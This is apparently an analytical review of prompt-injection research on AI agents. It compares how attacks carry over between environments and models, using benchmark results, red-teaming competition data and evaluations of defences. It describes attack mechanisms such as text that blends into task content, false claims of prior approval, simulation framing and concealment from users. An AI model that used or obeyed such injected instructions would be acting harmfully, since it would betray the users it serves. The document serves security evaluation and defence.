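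GPT-5 was much harder to attack, with an attack success rate of 4.7% over all 80 pairs. The attack texts never succeeded on Travel, so their success rate in the three familiar workplaces must have been about 6%. Within those workplaces, they did at least as well on new pairs of tasks as on the practice pairs. But if the 18 practice pairs were all among the 80 test pairs, as the paper's categories suggest, only 12 pairs in those workplaces had both a new user task and a new attacker goal.

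Chance is unlikely to explain why none of the four texts succeeded against GPT-5 in Travel. At least one attack on GPT-5 succeeded on 24 of the 80 pairs (30%), all outside Travel. If those 24 had been distributed at random among the 80 pairs, the chance of none being in Travel would be about 1 in 4,500. The true chance is somewhat higher because pairs share tasks, but something about Travel, or about these texts in Travel, probably prevented the attacks from succeeding there.

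Hofer and colleagues describe a difference in attack style that might explain this. Blunt commands often worked on Qwen3-4B whatever the agent was doing, while GPT-5 tended to ignore them. The attacks that did work on GPT-5 looked like part of the task. Text that passes for part of a bill would look out of place in a hotel listing. If this holds for other models, attacks will carry over less well as models learn to ignore generic commands, and testers will learn less about other environments from tests in a few familiar ones.

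How well an attack carries over also depends on which model writes it. When GPT-5-mini wrote the attacks instead of GPT-5, the success rate of the reusable texts on Qwen3-4B fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, while the rate for texts tailored to a single pair fell only from 44.6% to 36.6%. A weak attacker can therefore make tasks and environments look more different from one another than they are. The study's second method, which uses the target model's internal calculations to search for effective strings of characters, also lost more of its success on Travel than the first did.

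### An attacker trained only on GitHub tasks

Yin and colleagues tested a four-billion-parameter language model trained to write attacks using only the 180 cases in AgentDyn's GitHub suite. It was trained against a series of increasingly resistant models, ending with GPT-5.6 Terra. They then had it write ten texts for every case in all three AgentDyn suites. Each cell below gives ASR@10, with the success rate for a single attempt in brackets.

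| Model attacked | GitHub (180 cases, all practised) | Daily Life (200 cases) | Shopping (180 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58.3% (29.2%) | 45.0% (17.9%) | 31.7% (7.9%) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 80.0% (48.2%) | 47.0% (14.4%) | 15.0% (2.4%) |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 94.4% (80.6%) | 97.0% (67.7%) | 94.4% (66.2%) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25.6% (11.0%) | 20.0% (4.3%) | 20.0% (4.9%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.7% (7.9%) | 2.5% (0.3%) | 3.3% (0.7%) |

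Much of what the attacker model learned in one environment carried over to another. Before training, it had no success against GPT-6 Luna or DeepSeek v4 Flash in any of the three suites. Training it only on GitHub tasks raised its ASR@10 in Shopping to 15.0% against GPT-6 Luna and 94.4% against DeepSeek v4 Flash.

A follow-up experiment supports this. The attacker practiced more on the GitHub cases, this time against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, and its ASR@10 against that model rose from 35.5% to 73.5% in Daily Life and from 25.0% to 74.4% in Shopping. The test cases were the same before and after, so an easier environment can't explain the gain.

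The measured loss in attack success depends on the number of attempts. Against GPT-6 Luna, the success rate in GitHub is about five times the rate in Shopping with ten attempts, but 20 times with one. Against DeepSeek v4 Flash, the success rate within ten attempts (ASR@10) is the same in GitHub and Shopping, while the single-attempt rate falls from 80.6% to 66.2%. When an attack succeeds in nearly every case within ten attempts, ASR@10 can no longer show a difference between environments.

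The GitHub column covers the same cases the attacker practised on. A drop from GitHub to Daily Life could therefore come from the new environment or from the new cases, and Yin and colleagues held back no GitHub cases to separate the two effects. The study of Travel was better in this respect because it included new pairs in familiar workplaces.

Daily Life and Shopping are also weak tests of transfer to a new environment, because they share all or nearly all of their applications with the GitHub suite. AgentDojo, which the attacker never practised on, is a stronger test. ASR@10 against GPT-5.6 Terra was 29.9% overall on AgentDojo, or 43.0% with the four workplaces weighted equally, compared with 45.0% on AgentDyn.

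In every suite, the attacker also received a description of the user's task and the place where its text would appear. Someone who plants text on a real website rarely knows what a visitor's agent has been asked to do. The results therefore show how well an attacker's skill carries over when it has this information, which is probably an upper limit for attackers that know less.

### A change of model as well as environment

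Only the first row of the table isolates the change of environment, because GPT-5.6 Terra is the only model there that the attacker practised against. The other rows change both the environment and the model, and the two effects can add up. Within the GitHub suite, switching from Terra to GPT-5.6 Sol cut ASR@10 from 58.3% to 16.7%, and also switching to Daily Life cut it to 2.5%, or five cases out of 200.

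An attack that carries over to new environments can still fail on other models, and the reverse is also possible. Hofer and colleagues took reusable strings developed on Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models in the same environments, using 20 pairs on which attacks had worked on Qwen3-4B. The success rate was 47.5% on Qwen3-4B, 36.0% on the larger Qwen3-32B, 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and below 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

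The zero for GPT-5 on Travel is a different kind of failure, because the researchers also used GPT-5 to develop those texts. A developer who reads that an attack "doesn't transfer" needs to know which kind the study found. Failure on other models is a little reassuring to the makers of those models, while failure in another environment is some evidence of how widely a test result applies.

### Poor transfer or a harder environment

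The fall from 58.3% in GitHub to 31.7% in Shopping may reflect how easy each environment is to attack, rather than imperfect transfer. The same attacker, against the same model, reached 91.4% in AgentDojo's Slack environment, which it had never seen. Slack is probably easy to attack, since it was also the workplace, out of four, where attacks succeeded most often against GPT-4o in 2024 and against Qwen3-4B in the study by Hofer and colleagues. In that study, tailored attacks succeeded in about 67% of Slack runs.

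A lower rate could equally mean that the new environment is harder for every attack. Shopping shows some evidence of this. Yin and colleagues also tried a standard attack text not adapted to any of the suites. Against a Qwen model with the SecOPD defence, it succeeded in 3.9% of GitHub cases (about seven), 6.0% of Daily Life cases (about 12) and 0.6% of Shopping cases (about one). These counts are small, but Shopping again had the lowest rate. Shopping tasks are also the longest in AgentDyn, and attacks on GPT-4o worked less well on long tasks.

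The standard text never succeeded against the other models in any suite, so its results on them can't show which environment is hardest.

From GitHub to Shopping, the attacker's odds of success within ten attempts fell by a factor of 3 against GPT-5.6 Terra and by a factor of 23 against GPT-6 Luna, so a single level of difficulty for each suite doesn't fit the results either. Shopping may be especially hard to attack when GPT-6 Luna is the agent, or the tactics the attacker learned on GitHub tasks may work against GPT-6 Luna only in that setting.

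The evidence on the zero for Travel is mixed. Plain, unoptimised instructions worked on Qwen3-4B in about 25% of Slack runs and 20% of Banking runs, but almost never in Travel or Workspace, which suggests that Travel is hard to attack, at least with crude attempts. However, an attacker that had practised in none of Travel, Banking or Workspace had more success against GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer model from the same company, in Travel than in the other two.

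Travel therefore doesn't seem to protect OpenAI's models in general, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the zero result. Also, one attacker reused fixed texts, while the other tailored its text to each case.

Hofer and colleagues may already have the missing comparison in their logs. They also developed tailored texts for individual pairs, including the 20 Travel pairs, with GPT-5 as the target. These texts succeeded in 4.5% of runs overall, and on about 14% of pairs within four attempts, but the researchers break results down by workplace only for Qwen3-4B. If the tailored texts also failed on Travel, the reusable texts' lack of success there is little evidence about transfer, but if they succeeded on several Travel pairs, it would be strong evidence that the reusable texts didn't carry over.

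### A grid of training and test environments

To separate poor transfer from difficulty, researchers need an attacker trained in the environment where they test. Let $r_{ij}$ be the success rate of an attacker trained in environment $i$ and tested on new cases in environment $j$. The drop between the two environments then splits into two parts:

$$r_{ii}-r_{ij}=\underbrace{(r_{ii}-r_{jj})}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}+\underbrace{(r_{jj}-r_{ij})}_{\text{loss from training elsewhere}}.$$

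Both parts contain $r_{jj}$, the rate for an attacker trained and tested in the new environment, and neither study reports it for a comparable attacker. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the drop from GitHub to Shopping is 26.6 points. If an attacker trained on Shopping reached 35% there, difficulty would account for 23.3 points of the drop and training elsewhere for 3.3. If it reached 70%, Shopping would be the easier environment, and training elsewhere would have lowered the attacker's rate by 38.3 points.

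A high rate in an unseen environment is good evidence that an attack carries over, while a low rate is ambiguous. No attacker can exceed 100%, so by the formula, the loss from training elsewhere is at most $100\%-r_{ij}$. That limit is 8.6 points in Slack and 68.3 points in Shopping.

A full grid has a row for each training environment and a column for each test environment. The table shows how much of that grid exists for Muse Spark 1.2 and the attacker that had extra practice against it.

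| Attacker's practice | Tested on GitHub | Tested on Daily Life | Tested on Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GitHub | 100.0% (practised cases) | 73.5% | 74.4% |
| Daily Life | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Shopping | Not run | Not run | Not run |

Comparing the first two rows shows that practice on GitHub helps an attacker in other environments. Only the last two rows could show how much better an attacker would do after practicing in the target environment.

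To fill them in, researchers must test the diagonal on cases that are new to the attacker. Holding back some pairs of user tasks and goals isn't enough, because those pairs can share a task or a goal with the training pairs. The GitHub suite has 20 user tasks and nine goals, so training on ten of the tasks and five of the goals would leave 40 cases in which both are new. With 40 cases, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points, so researchers would need to repeat the test with different splits or write more tasks.

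Every attacker would also need the same amount of practice and the same chance to learn. When Yin and colleagues trained an attacker directly against GPT-5.6 Terra, it never succeeded, even on GitHub tasks, so it had no successes to learn from. If the same happened in Shopping, the diagonal rate would be low because training had failed, and Shopping would look harder than it is. Training each attacker against the same series of weaker models in its own environment would reduce this problem, but attackers would still be at a disadvantage in environments where early successes are rare.

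Researchers could come closest to what a developer wants to know by training a further set of attackers, each on every environment except the one used to test it. They would also need a separate grid for each model, so that differences between models don't affect the comparison.

The time needed looks manageable for small models. The reusable texts in the Travel study took about 2.4 hours per run to develop. At that rate, four runs for each of AgentDojo's four workplaces would take about 38 hours.

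### AutoInject's eight pairs

Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) present AutoInject in *Learning to Inject*. The method trains a small language model to write a short ending for a standard attack text. They developed endings against GPT-5-nano on five Banking pairs where the attack had worked best, then reused the endings on eight AgentDojo pairs, two from each workplace.

The endings succeeded in 10.0% of runs on GPT-5-nano, the only model that stayed the same. Two of the eight pairs are from Banking, so successes there alone could produce a rate of up to 25%. The paper doesn't report AutoInject's rates by workplace, so all the successes could have come from Banking and none from the other three workplaces.

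An earlier trained attacker, RL-Hammer, practised on 114 Banking cases and scored 25.0% on the same eight pairs, succeeding on both Banking pairs and failing on the other six. Those failures may not show that its attacks don't carry over, because other results in the paper suggest that pairs outside Banking are harder to attack. When AutoInject practised on each pair separately, with GPT-5-nano as the target, it succeeded in 36.57% of Banking cases but only 11.49% of cases across AgentDojo, which implies a rate of roughly 7% outside Banking. At that rate, an attacker would fail on all of six randomly chosen pairs about 65% of the time, even after practising on each one.

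AutoInject had higher success rates against other models. On GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the endings developed on GPT-5-nano succeeded in 48.3% and 55.8% of runs on the eight pairs. Even if every run on the two Banking pairs succeeded, the rates on the other six were at least 31% and 41%, so the attack did work outside Banking. But the standard text may account for some of this success. Without a learned ending, it succeeded against these two models in about 23% of cases across AgentDojo, and Chen and colleagues don't report its rate on the eight pairs.

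The difficulty of the attacker's goal also distorts these results. The researchers reused the endings within Banking, on 16 user tasks with one fixed attacker goal. Gemini 2.5 Flash carried out the goal in 1.7% of those runs, compared with 55.8% in the test across four workplaces. It is more likely that the fixed goal was hard to get Gemini 2.5 Flash to carry out than that the attack worked far better outside the environment where it was developed.

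### From an email assistant to a coding agent

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) collected attacks written by people rather than programs in a public contest. Contestants attacked a simulated email assistant, usually to make it send a particular email. The researchers then tried the same attack texts, unchanged, on a simple coding agent with different instructions and a different task. The emails became entries in a data file, and the user asked the agent to summarise the file's topics.

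The attacks succeeded against GPT-4o in 58% of cases in the original setting and 37% in the new one. Participants had written them against other models.

The new environment is more like the original than the term "coding agent" implies. The agent still read emails and had a tool for sending them, and the attacker's goal was the same. It didn't have to repair a program or work through a code project, where hostile text might appear in a comment or an error message. Abdelnabi and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, and it covers only one new setting.

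They also used a language model to rewrite successful attacks for different goals. The rewritten attacks made GPT-4o upload a file in 28% of cases and delete a calendar entry in 45%. This 17-point gap is nearly as large as the 21-point drop between the email assistant and the coding agent. Nobody wrote attacks specifically for the coding agent, so that drop could mean either that the attacks suit email better or that an agent is harder to divert while it is summarising a file.

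## What public attack competitions show about failures shared across scenarios

Public competitions can help show whether failures in different environments have a common cause, because they bring in hundreds of people with different ideas for attacks. An automated attacker can show only whether its own style of attack carries over to new environments.

The organisers write a fixed list of scenarios. Each scenario specifies the agent's job, where the hostile text goes and which harmful action counts as a successful attack, so it is closer to a single AgentDojo test case than to a whole workplace. Participants choose which scenarios and models to attack and how many times to try.

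These choices affect the attack success rate (ASR). In AgentDojo, every test case counts equally, but in a competition, a scenario counts in proportion to the number of attempts on it. Suppose attacks succeed in 10% of attempts on an easy scenario and 1% on a hard one. The overall ASR is 8.2% if participants make 80% of their attempts on the easy scenario and 2.8% if they make 80% on the hard one, although the agent is equally vulnerable in both cases.

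### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The security firm Gray Swan ran the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena with several AI developers and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded in 8,648 of them (3.2%).

Each scenario starts partway through a conversation, just as the agent reads the hostile text. The agent then has one turn, in which it can call several tools. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which is more than most real attackers would know.

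In most scenarios, an attack also had to stay hidden from the user to count as successful. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its attack success rate was 8.5% because its final reply met the other criteria, such as concealment, in only about half of those attempts. An attack can therefore be scored as a failure even when the agent carried out the harmful action, if the agent then mentions it to the user.

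| Setting | Scenarios | What the agent worked with | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 18 | Prepared or model-generated tool outputs | 4.82% |
| Computer use | 8 | Small web pages, such as a booking system | 3.13% |
| Coding | 15 | Copies of real projects and records of real coding sessions | 2.51% |

The differences between settings are hard to interpret. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios may resemble the models' safety training data. The computer-use results cover only 10 of the 13 models because the other three can't process images. One of those three, Kimi K2, had an above-average overall attack success rate of 4.8%, so the computer-use rate might have been higher with all 13.

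The published margins of error are less than 0.2 points, but they were calculated as if each attempt were independent. The computer-use figure comes from only eight scenarios, and 50 people accounted for about 88% of all activity in the competition. The ranking of settings by failure rate differs between models. Claude Opus 4.5 failed more often in computer use (1.1%) than in tool use (0.6%).

The paper reports how many scenarios each model failed at least once, but not the success rate for each scenario. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios counted and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them, with four pilot scenarios excluded.

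Opus's failures seem to be concentrated in certain scenarios. Its attack success rate of 0.5% over 12,000 attempts amounts to about 60 successes, which fell in 13 of the 37 scenarios. If they had been scattered at random, they would have reached about 30. Perhaps participants who found an attack that worked kept using it in the same scenario. Even so, a suite of four scenarios drawn at random from the 37 would miss all 13 about 16% of the time.

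### Grouping similar attacks

To find attacks that worked in several scenarios, the researchers turned the text of each successful attack into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. They calculated the similarity of each pair of attacks, where 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. They linked pairs with a similarity above 0.8, treated each connected set as a group, and kept the groups that covered at least three scenarios. Because links can form chains, two attacks in the same group may have a similarity below 0.8.

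Five groups qualified:

| Attacks in the group | Scenarios | Models | Participants | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 0.920 |
| 11 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 0.829 |
| 18 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0.833 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.991 |
| 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0.845 |

The largest group of attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. No setting has more than 18 scenarios, so these attacks must have worked in at least two of the three settings. This is good evidence that some failures don't depend on a particular kind of environment.

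The attacks in the largest group did not necessarily work reliably. The group contains 63 successful attacks, which can cover at most a third of the 189 combinations of 21 scenarios and nine models. Its success rate can't be calculated because the grouping leaves out failed attempts, but a broader category gives a rough idea. The attacks in the group present the conversation as a simulation, and attempts that used a game, simulation or fictional setting succeeded 3.7% of the time, only slightly above the average for all attempts.

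Together, the five groups contain 117 of the 8,648 successful attacks, or 1.4%. The other successful attacks may still share ideas, because two people can use the same trick in very different words.

One participant wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group. Participants could reuse whatever had worked, and Dziemian and colleagues warn that this may inflate apparent transfer between models. Reuse may inflate apparent transfer between scenarios too. The attacks did work in 21 scenarios, but they reflect one person's discovery rather than 21 independent ones. Someone with a working template also has little reason to look for weaknesses specific to each scenario, so the competition may undercount those.

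The group of 19 attacks is better evidence that people can find the same weakness independently, because nine participants contributed to it. But it covers only three scenarios, and the nine participants may all have known the same published techniques.

According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, some families of attack can often transfer across scenarios and models. The evidence from reruns is mainly about transfer between models. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on other models, apparently keeping each in its original scenario. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but this doesn't show whether they would work in a different scenario.

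The researchers also sorted the attempts into 27 strategies and listed the three most successful for each setting. Only one strategy appeared on more than one list, which suggests that the best approach depends on the setting. However, the overall success rates of 24 of the 27 strategies fall between 3.0% and 4.3%, so small changes in the results might produce different lists.

Later rounds of the Arena could better test whether failures are shared across scenarios. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026, and the organisers planned new scenarios for each. The organisers could take the template behind the 63 attacks, change only the attacker's goal, and try it equally often in every new scenario.

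### The 2025 competition

Gray Swan had run a larger competition in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and that more than 60,000 succeeded. The 44 scenarios allowed direct attacks by a malicious user as well as indirect injections, so the overall results aren't comparable with the Arena's.

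*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* defines shared attacks more strictly. It links two attacks only if they target different scenarios and have a similarity above 0.9. The groups it reports cover at least five scenarios and two models, with an average similarity above 0.9. Only two of the Arena's five groups, those with 63 and six attacks, meet these three conditions. The stricter rule for linking attacks might also split the group of 63, so the number of "universal" attacks depends partly on the cut-off researchers choose.

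The paper says most attacks were highly tailored to one scenario and model, but it also describes a template that needed only a new harmful request each time. The template worked in 58% of the scenarios tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% of those tested on Llama 3.3 70B. Both models are old, but these percentages are more informative than the size of a group because they also reflect the scenarios where the template failed.

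The prizes gave people a reason to reuse their attacks, because part of the $171,800 in prize money rewarded the total number of successes. On Gray Swan's leaderboard, the person in tenth place had 835 successes, so the top ten had at least 8,350, about 13% of all successes in a competition with almost 2,000 participants.

### AgentBeats Security Arena

The cloud company Lambda and the University of California, Berkeley ran the AgentBeats Security Arena in spring 2026. Teams submitted attacking or defending programs, all built on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. In each battle, the attacker had several rounds and could adapt to the defender's replies, while the defender kept no memory of earlier rounds. Teams practised on ten public scenarios, and the organisers then ran the programs on 21 held-out scenarios.

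Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, a company blog post, sorts 1,433 winning attacks from the held-out scenarios into ten groups. Four of the groups contain 664 of these attacks (46%) and cover 14 of the 21 scenarios. In one of the four, the attacker claims somebody has already approved the request. This worked on an agent that handles expenses and on another that reorders industrial supplies.

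Each of the other six groups is concentrated in one scenario. They may account for as many as 769 wins, or 54%. The four shared groups also had no wins in seven of the scenarios.

The post doesn't explain how Lambda formed the groups. If Lambda compared wording, attacks on the same scenario would tend to be grouped together because they mention the same things, such as invoices or door locks. Some of the six concentrated groups could then be tricks that also appear in other scenarios with different wording. A group could also look confined to one scenario because nobody tried its approach in the others.

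Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) describe the competition more fully in *Adaptive Adversaries* but don't include the ten-group analysis. They count 18,422 battles on the held-out scenarios, compared with 17,585 in the blog post, so the two sources may not cover quite the same data.

Their paper also shows that attack success varies widely between scenarios. The organisers ran one standard attacker against one standard defender 50 times in each held-out scenario, using gpt-oss-20b for both. The attacker won more than 70% of battles in seven scenarios and less than 20% in nine, including three where it won none.

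The 21 scenarios are less varied than their subjects suggest. In all of them, the defender reads some text and returns a structured decision, with no website or desktop to operate. An attack that works on both the expenses agent and the supplies agent therefore doesn't show that attacks transfer between interfaces. The organisers also developed the scenarios from seven types of attack and kept those that distinguished strong models from weak ones, so they are not a random sample of agents' jobs. Some attacks may carry over because the scenarios share a design.

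### Attackers on held-out scenarios

Between the public and held-out rankings, one attacking team fell from fifth to 20th and another rose from 18th to fifth. Lambda attributes these changes to the designs of the teams' programs. The program that fell was built to recognise the type of scenario and choose a specialised attack, while the one that rose used a general set of approaches and adapted its choice during the battle.

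Jain and colleagues see the same pattern in other teams, but the second-place team is an exception. It also classified scenarios, yet it stayed second on the held-out set. Its program could choose from a broad range of strategies, so the trouble may come from having too narrow a set of attacks for each type of scenario, not from classifying scenarios. The researchers looked for explanations after seeing the results, and 21 teams are too few to show which explanation is right.

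Some of the movement in the rankings may not be due to the new scenarios. Lambda's *Keeping 100k battles of untrusted agent code in their lane* explains that in the regular rounds, the top ten attackers met all the defenders, while lower-ranked attackers met only the top ten defenders. The number of battles in the final rounds suggests that most attackers faced nearly all the defenders, so lower-ranked attackers probably had easier opponents than before. This may have helped the team that rose from 18th. Chance also affects the order, especially in the middle of the table.

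Attackers' success on the ten public scenarios was a useful but unreliable guide to their success on the other 21. Across all attackers, the rank correlation between the two was 0.56, with a plausible range of 0.17 to 0.66.

### Counting domains or counting mechanisms

Lambda argues that domain coverage is the wrong measure of how thorough testing is. A company that tests its HR agent and then its finance agent knows which domains it has tried, but not which mechanisms (the underlying ways an attack persuades the model) it has missed. In one held-out scenario, where the agent sorts emails, attacks from three of the ten groups succeeded, so even a thousand more attempts from one of those groups would leave the other two untested.

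This is a good reason to count mechanisms, but the organisers' data also show why domains matter. Jain and colleagues ran the 21 scenarios on three larger models, with 15 battles per model in each scenario. In three scenarios, they found successful attacks that relied on false claims of authority. The table shows how many battles the attacker won.

| Agent's job | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
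|---|---|---|---|
| Selling goods in a game | 0 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Deciding whether to accept a research paper | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Controlling a smart home | 0 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

A tester who tried false authority on Gemini 2.5 Pro only in the smart home scenario would probably have concluded that the model resists it. A larger repeat of two of these scenarios gave similar results: attackers won 26 out of 60 with the research paper and one out of 60 in the smart home. The attackers chose their own wording, so their claims may not have been equally convincing in each scenario. But the results suggest that a model that resists a false claim about a door lock can still accept one about a conference.

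Opus 4.6 had an even more specific weakness. Attackers won nine of 15 battles in a scenario where a coding assistant had access to an earlier user's password. The suite has five other scenarios about leaking private data, such as an API key or a credit card number, and attackers won only one of 75 battles against Opus in them. Without the password scenario, Opus would have looked almost immune to this type of attack.

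A faulty check can also make a failure look more widespread than it is. In a scenario about support tickets, attackers were supposed to get a promotional code into a reply to another customer. They learned to pass the code off as a reference number, which the agent repeated back to them. An early version of the check counted 30 of these replies as wins, although none did any harm. When the organisers replayed winning attacks on other models, this scenario had the highest transfer rate, because almost any support agent will repeat a customer's reference number.

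A better scorecard would count combinations of mechanism and domain. The organisers could have one attacking program adapt each of the ten groups' approaches to each of the 21 scenarios, then run every combination five times. That would take 1,050 battles, as many as they ran with the standard attacker and defender. Testing every combination equally would show whether the six concentrated groups depend on their scenarios or whether nobody had tried them elsewhere. Five runs would find combinations where attacks often succeed, but would miss about three-quarters of the weaknesses that attackers can exploit 5% of the time.

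## Whether defences and model rankings hold in other environments

A defence can fail in a new environment by letting more attacks through or by stopping the agent from doing its ordinary work. Most published tests of defences use AgentDojo, so AgentDyn is a useful second environment for testing them. Its applications are similar to AgentDojo's, but its tasks all need replanning and contain helpful instructions.

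### Ten defences on AgentDyn

Li, Wen and colleagues tested ten defences. The table gives the results, averaged over the three suites. GPT-4o is the agent in every row except the last, where the defence is a separate model.

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after each tool call | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
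| Spotlighting | Marks tool output as untrusted | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Filters out suspected injections | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspected injections | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI | Filters out suspected injections | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Tool Filter | Keeps only the tools the request seems to need | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | Turns the request into a fixed program | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
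| Progent | Sets and updates permissions for each tool | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Plans first, then checks any departure from the plan | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | A model trained to ignore instructions in data | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

With each of the first three defences, GPT-4o was as useful as before when it wasn't under attack, but more than a quarter of attacks still succeeded. The next five reduced the attack success rate to below 5%, mainly by stopping the agent from working.

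Tool Filter and CaMeL fail because they fix a plan before the agent has seen anything. When a purchase turns out to need a one-time code sent by email, Tool Filter has often already removed the email tool, because buying something didn't seem to require it, and CaMeL's program has no step for fetching the code. DRIFT also starts from a plan but can approve changes to it, which probably explains why it preserved more of the agent's usefulness. Progent updates its permissions as the agent works, but Li, Wen and colleagues found that it chose permissions poorly when there were many tools, and that its errors built up over a long task until it blocked almost everything useful.

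A helpful notice telling the user to look for a code in the inbox and an attack are both instructions in outside content, and the filters PIGuard and ProtectAI often couldn't tell them apart. Another filter, PromptGuard 2, rarely flagged the helpful notices, but when it did detect an attack, it discarded the whole tool output, including the information the agent needed.

Meta SecAlign offers the best compromise in the table, though it also did worse on AgentDyn than on AgentDojo, where it completed about 80% of tasks under attack and attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time. The researchers credit its security training with making it more useful, since the Llama model it came from completed only 10% of AgentDyn's tasks without an attack. The increase from 10% to 55% is so large that it may have another cause, such as a difference in how the two models call tools.

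These defences stop even a better model from completing most tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of AgentDyn's tasks without a defence, 13.3% with PIGuard and none with ProtectAI or Tool Filter. The standard attack almost never works against the undefended model, so ProtectAI had almost no successful attacks to prevent. A stronger attack would make the comparison fairer to the defences.

### New applications or new task structure

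The defences also failed in AgentDyn's Daily Life suite, which, unlike the other two suites, adds no kind of application that AgentDojo lacks. This suggests that unfamiliar applications, such as the shop and GitHub, were not the only reason the defences failed. With ProtectAI, none of the 12 models completed any Daily Life tasks. GPT-4o completed 55% of them undefended, 15% with PIGuard, 10% with Tool Filter and none with CaMeL.

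The number of tools alone also cannot explain Progent's result. Daily Life has 27 tools, one fewer than AgentDojo's Travel workplace. GPT-4o completed 55% of the Daily Life tasks without a defence. With Progent, it completed only four of the 60 tasks overall, so it completed at most 20% of those in Daily Life.

The structure of the tasks therefore looks like the main cause. But AgentDyn changed several parts of that structure together, so the overall results don't separate the effect of each change. A quick check that needs no new environment would be to score the defences separately on the six AgentDojo tasks that already require replanning. If a defence fails on those six and succeeds on the other 91, replanning would be a likely cause, although six tasks could reveal only a large effect.

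### A second comparison with adaptive attacks

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested many of the same defences on both benchmarks. They compared AgentDojo's fixed attack with an adaptive one, in which a language model revises the planted text over six rounds and is told only how often each version works. They left out AgentDojo's Workspace because its long documents often prevented agents from completing either the user's task or the attacker's. Three of the researchers also worked on AgentDyn, so this second comparison is not fully independent.

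Usefulness again differed greatly between the two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, Progent lowered task completion without an attack by at most seven percentage points. On AgentDyn, it lowered overall task completion to below 7% for both models tested, from 46.7% for GPT-4o-mini and 36.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models completed 18.3% of AgentDyn tasks with DRIFT and 1.7% with ProtectAI, which had already cut task completion heavily on AgentDojo.

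Ma and colleagues also changed the filters to remove only flagged sentences and keep the rest of the output. With PIGuard, GPT-4o-mini completed 25.0% of AgentDyn's 60 tasks in their test, compared with 16.7% in the test by Li, Wen and colleagues, a difference of five tasks. Without any defence, Gemini 2.5 Flash's results differ by four tasks between the two studies, so some of PIGuard's improvement may be noise. The change made no difference for ProtectAI.

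Protection against attacks changed much less between the benchmarks. The table shows attack success rates for GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | AgentDojo, fixed attack | AgentDojo, adaptive attack | AgentDyn, fixed attack | AgentDyn, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 7.7% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 6.6% | 14.8% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 8.2% | 19.1% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 21.4% | 36.6% |

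DataFilter, a language model that removes suspected injections, was the weakest of the four defences in every column, and DRIFT was the strongest in all but one. PIGuard's results changed far more between the fixed and adaptive attacks on AgentDojo than between benchmarks. A developer who has tried only a fixed attack may therefore learn more about security from a better attack than from a new set of applications, but still needs new tasks to find out whether the agent can still work.

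ProtectAI performs especially poorly on AgentDyn. With this defence, the agent completed about one in 60 user tasks, yet it carried out the attacker's goal in almost a fifth of cases under the adaptive attack. Ma and colleagues explain that an attack can pass as ordinary data, while a filter that looks for instructions also removes legitimate instructions.

One defence, ROPE, kept most of the agent's usefulness on both benchmarks and resisted the adaptive attack. It tracks where sensitive values, such as account numbers, come from and doesn't fix the plan in advance. *AutoDojo*'s lead researcher also led the development of ROPE, so a test by another group would be valuable. The AgentDyn comparison did not include CaMeL because CaMeL needs extensive security policies written for each suite. Moving it to a new domain therefore takes extra work, even if the tasks there are simple.

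Ma and colleagues also sorted user tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" leaves nothing open, while a request to do everything on a to-do list leaves the action open. Against undefended GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, the fixed attack succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the request was fully specified, 63.9% when details were missing and 87.5% when the action was open. The same pattern appeared in AgentDyn's GitHub and Shopping suites but not in Daily Life, where attacks succeeded in more than 66% of cases for all three kinds of request.

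This may partly explain why attacks work so often in AgentDojo's Slack workplace. None of Slack's 21 user tasks is fully specified, while 13 of Travel's 20 are. Some of the apparent weakness in team chat could therefore come from the suite's particular user tasks.

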